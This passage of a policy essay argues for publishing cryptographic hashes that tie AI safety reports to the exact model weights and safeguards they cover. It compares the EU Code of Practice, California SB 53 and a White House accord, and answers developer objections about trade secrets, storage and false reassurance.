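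The draft is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard. Such drafts lapse after six months, and this one expired on October 2, 2026. The draft also has no record for safety tests or safeguards, so a user could trace an answer back to the training data without finding out which safety report applies. The deployment record includes a hardware attestation, but the draft's checking procedure never verifies it, so someone who followed the procedure exactly would still be relying on the provider's word. A newer draft by Tsyrulnikov (2026), also not a standard, puts a model hash and the enclave's measurements into one signed receipt.

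### What current rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed of the current rules. Developers can follow it, or use another method, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying obligations on August 2, 2026.

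The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models. Their developers give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes each version, explains how the versions' safeguards differ, and includes the system prompt. Under the chapter, the same weights with different safeguards are different versions, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would each need a description. But its measures on Model Reports do not mention hashes, and developers can label the versions however they like.

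The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a developer had wrongly marked 50 of Tern's 1,000 answers as refusals, five samples would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. If the developer had published a transcripts root, the Office could pick the items itself and check that nobody had altered them.

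Developers must update the report when a change materially undermines their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update has a version number, a date and a list of changes, but these describe the report and would not show whether the weights had changed.

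The *Model Documentation Form*, in the Code's transparency chapter, calls for evidence of "Model authenticity", such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed" or, for a hosted service, the address of the endpoint, "where available". An endpoint's address does not identify the model behind it, so the form helps least with hosted models, where the need is greatest. The entry also goes only to regulators who request it, not to the public.

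California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its transparency section, Business and Professions Code section 22757.12, requires developers to publish a report for each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers, described by the law firm ZwillGen as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require a hash or any other exact identifier.

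The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A published hash would make this ban easier to enforce, since it is simpler to prove that a developer cited the wrong weights than that a vague description misled people. Still, California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) limits the fine to $1 million per violation. By Cankaya's condition, the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that from a false report, even if it was certain to get caught. The damage to its reputation would have to outweigh the remaining gain.

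Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). None of these four commitments requires a public report, a method of identifying models or a hash.

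The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Rule | How a report identifies the model | Whether an update needs a new report | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
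| EU Code, safety chapter | Descriptions of each version | Yes, if the change is material | Not in the measures on reports |
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Model name and names of public versions | Developers keep the form up to date | An example for downloadable models |
| SB 53 | No exact identifier | Yes, if the modification is substantial | No |
| White House Accord | No report required | No | No |

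The auditors' contracts are an easy place to improve. An auditor judging whether a company's controls work needs to know which controls it examined, and could cite a manifest hash without a new law.

### Objections from developers

Developers may worry about security and trade secrets. A hash does not reveal the weights, but an unsalted weights root shows when two products use the same model. A company that sells one model at two prices might prefer to hide this. The company could publish a salted hash and let only regulators see which products match. The European Commission (2025) notes that the authorities and companies that receive the EU's documentation form must protect trade secrets, and SB 53 allows developers to redact their public reports. A redacted report could include a salted hash of the full version, so that an inspector who later requested the full version could check that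 the developer had not changed the hidden passages.

Some developers probably compute the necessary hashes already. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification (Mayer Brown, 2025). Comparing hashes is the usual way to detect a modified file. Escrow is a greater security risk because it creates extra copies of the weights. A company could adopt Tang's first two steps and keep the only copy itself.

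Using hashes would not require a company to write a new safety report every time it changes a hosted product, which addresses another complaint, that these products change too often for that. The company's release software could log a new manifest hash automatically after every change, and the company could write a new report only for material changes. If regulators saw forty changes in the log since the last report, they could ask why the company considered all of them immaterial.

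Keeping old weights costs less than it sounds. The EU Code requires developers to keep their documentation for ten years, but that rule does not mention the weights. If Tern's developer released a new version every week for ten years, all 520 versions would take up about 73 TB. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the total would be about a petabyte, still little for a company that runs large data centres. MIRI's rule would cost more, because a thousand checkpoints from one training run of Tern would take up 140 TB. Their hashes would fit into 32 KB, but a commitment is useless if the developer has deleted the file behind it. Guarding all these copies for a decade may well cost more than the disks.

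The objection about false reassurance is harder to answer. People could read "hash verified" as "safe", just as many internet users thought the browser padlock meant a website was trustworthy, when it only meant the connection was encrypted. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome in 2023 for this reason. Developers should print the specific fact the hash supports rather than a general badge. For example, they could print "same weights and safeguards as in the September safety report" with a link to the results.
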